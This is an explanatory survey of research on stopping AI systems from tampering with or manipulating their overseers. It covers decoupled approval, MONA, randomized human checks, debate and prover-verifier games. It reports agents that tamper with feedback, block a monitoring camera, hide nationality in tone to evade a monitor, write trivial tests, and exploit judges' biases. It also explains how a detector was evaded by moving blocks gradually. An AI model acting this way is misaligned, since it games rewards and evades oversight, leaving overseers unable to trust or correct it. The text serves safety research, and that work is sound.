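Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, asked how to train a system that can influence every channel people use to tell it what they want. Their supervisor gives *approval*, a number for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. In ordinary training, the system takes an action and then receives approval for that same action. If the action tampers with the supervisor's computer, the resulting false number becomes the reward for that action.

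*Decoupled approval* breaks this link. In each situation, the policy draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second, and training makes the second more or less probable according to the rating. If the first action adds 10 to every rating the supervisor enters, the extra 10 goes to whichever action the policy asked about.

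Let π(k) be the probability of choosing action k, δ(k) the supervisor's true approval of it, and c the corruption caused by the action carried out. Each update is proportional to

(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)

where ∇ log π(k) is the direction in which to change the policy's internal numbers to make k more probable. Because the policy draws the two actions independently, the corruption contributes, on average,

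(average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k))

The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1:

Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

A bonus that is the same for every question pushes up the probability of every action, and these pushes cancel out.

Suppose a policy can either work or tamper, and does each half the time. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever number the supervisor enters. If a single internal number sets the log-odds of tampering, ∇ log π is +0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working. The four combinations are equally likely:

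| Action carried out | Action asked about | Recorded approval | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average push is −0.25, the same as it would be without any corruption. In ordinary training, only the first and last rows can occur. The average push is then +2.25, so the policy learns to tamper.

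The proof assumes that corruption changes the answer to every question by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise approval only for themselves. Suppose tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering. The third row's push then shrinks to −0.5, and the average becomes +1. If p is the probability of tampering, the average push is

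p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is positive only if p is above 10%, whereas the push in ordinary training, 9p(1 − p), is positive no matter how rare tampering is. Decoupling would therefore still protect a policy that seldom tampers, but not one that already tampers often. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggested that their guarantees might hold if such actions are rare enough.

Persuasion can easily break the assumption. An assistant that puts its user in a good mood may raise approval of everything by about the same amount, which averages out. But if it convinces the user that flattery is helpful, it raises approval of flattery in particular.

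The researchers tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The two approval rows come from the same learning algorithm:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
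| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental, and the decoupled agent did no worse. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. Each figure comes from only two or three training runs. The approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was much more reliable than a person's would be. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term effects of actions that the agent often had not taken.

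Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The agents in the third row learned only from the approval of each step, so they gained nothing by looking for the blocks. They tampered when their route to the apples happened to pass one.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, develop this idea for language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards of all the steps after it, so a step that prepares a later hack gets part of the proceeds. MONA credits a step only with its own reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be:

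Ordinary: r(now) + r(next step) + … + r(last step)

MONA: r(now) + approval(now)

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests than under ordinary training, but higher on a set of good tests that it never saw.

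In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh, but warned of "very little disposable income" when the researchers changed the nationality to English and nothing else. The MONA model did not do this, because the rewriting step received no reward from the decision that followed. Its score was about the best possible for a model that doesn't know the nationality.

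In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. In all three experiments, both methods received the same supervision, so the difference came from how training assigned credit.

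MONA assumes approval reflects what the overseer can foresee, not what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the hack came back, and the tone of the summary now influenced the copy. Replacing the overseer's own forecast with a prediction market could fail similarly. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would do well.

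The overseer also remains a target of manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA policy has no incentive to influence later rewards, but still has one to influence the current approval, for instance by convincing a human that an action will turn out well. MONA also doesn't help against hacks that need only one step, such as writing the expected test results into a program. And the policy can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

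In the camera experiment, the approval came from calculating the value of each step under the intended behaviour, which is rarely possible outside a toy problem. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between them served as approval. The first two rows below come from the original project's released data:

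| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The last zero is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might teach it to do the task or to exploit the classifiers. Like the reward models that policies overoptimise, the classifiers are learned from limited data, so learned approval reintroduces a grader the agent could exploit, which MONA with a perfect overseer doesn't have.

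### Checks that nobody can predict

Paul Christiano's proposal keeps a human overseer but very rarely involves them. His essay *human in the counterfactual loop* describes a system that makes many fast decisions, such as which assets to buy. For each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. If the coin comes up heads, a person reviews the decision, possibly long afterwards. Whatever the coin shows, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if it came up heads. Dai describes this kind of oversight as the counterfactual Oracle applied to imitating people.

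Random checks could also work as a deterrent in training. Let G be what a policy gains from undetected manipulation, L the penalty if someone catches it, q the chance of a check and d the chance that a check reveals the manipulation. Manipulation doesn't pay if

q × d × L > (1 − q × d) × G

If people check 1% of outputs and catch half of the manipulation they look at, the penalty has to be more than 199 times the gain to remove the incentive to manipulate. If they check only 0.001%, Christiano's figure, the penalty has to be about 200,000 times the gain, and the policy would hardly ever receive it in training.

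The condition is much easier to meet if only the checked outputs earn any reward. Both sides then contain the factor q, which cancels:

d × L > (1 − d) × G

When half of the manipulation is discovered, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. Rarer checks make learning slower but don't weaken the deterrent. The policy must be unable to predict whether an output will be checked, so it is safest to decide this at random after the output is finished. A policy that behaves well only when it sees signs of a test then gains nothing from looking for them.

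But the reviewer is now the grader, and whether the penalty removes the incentive depends on d, the reviewer's detection rate. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study rejected only about 35% of the trained model's wrong answers. With reviewers like them, the penalty would have to be almost twice the gain, and further training could lower d again. Christiano's design gives the reviewer more time for each decision, which should help, but he accepts that the system will still make any mistake that a human overseer would miss.

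### Paying a rival to expose the manipulation

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Each system can still gain by misleading the judge, but its opponent gains by exposing the deception. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly, and on the judge being able to recognise a good refutation.

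Some evidence supports the first part. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. That favours the truth only if those beliefs are correct, since a mistaken model could be just as persuasive.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with language models as judges. They compared it with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge can question the model. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, and a harder test is to compare debate with no help at all. When the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge were more accurate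 with debate than without help. On the other tasks, debate helped little or not at all.

The same study also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it thought correct. When the model had chosen wrongly, judges noticed much more often in a debate than in a consultation. This matters for training because a judge who simply agrees with a confident model will reinforce its mistakes. But the study didn't train the debaters to win, so it couldn't show whether they would learn to exploit the judge.

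In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of these votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only as a held-out check.

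| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the program. The larger benefit came later in training, when accuracy stayed close to its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. Developers without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training, so avoiding that decline matters more to them than a gain of two percentage points.

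However, the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs its criticisms grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think training by debate without such measures probably leads to judge hacking, and admit that the limit may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

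Debate keeps the incentive to sway the judge but gives it to two opposing systems and relies on them to counter each other. This works only if the judge's biases don't favour one side. Having the judge commit to an answer before seeing the arguments helps little, because debate is meant for problems that the judge can't solve.

People may judge debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), participants chose between a true and a false statement on a specialised subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

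The results for models were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models knew far more than the participants at the start, so they had less to gain. The participants' accuracy of 57.6% was still low, since guessing would give 50%. Groups of people reached 65.3% with weighted voting, while no group method significantly helped the models. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters either, so people might do worse against systems that had practised on them.

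### Training the judge as well

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment never changed, so any weakness in it remained exploitable throughout training. A *prover-verifier game* trains the judge too. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had one large model play two roles on school mathematics problems. It earned reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful" prover and with wrong solutions when it played the "sneaky" prover. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier rounds, labelled as right or wrong.

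The sneaky prover needed more and more training to get past the verifier. The researchers also tested verifiers against separate attackers trained with three different reward rules. After the first round, none of these attackers beat a verifier with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attacker until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

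People also had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Over the rounds, they got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, though the second result comes from a pilot study with a flawed design. Wrong solutions that fool a small model therefore also seem to be harder for people to catch. A model trained only to get the right answer became more accurate, but its solutions grew so long and strange that people could hardly check them.

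Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), reports that accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Its method avoids this loss by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that the verifier can check.

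The verifier improves only because the sneaky prover's solutions can be labeled as wrong, so training requires known correct answers. A program could use those answers to score the prover's answers directly, so the game's main benefit is that people can follow the solutions. The verifier would be more useful on problems without known answers, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems and did not test whether its robustness carries over to other problems.
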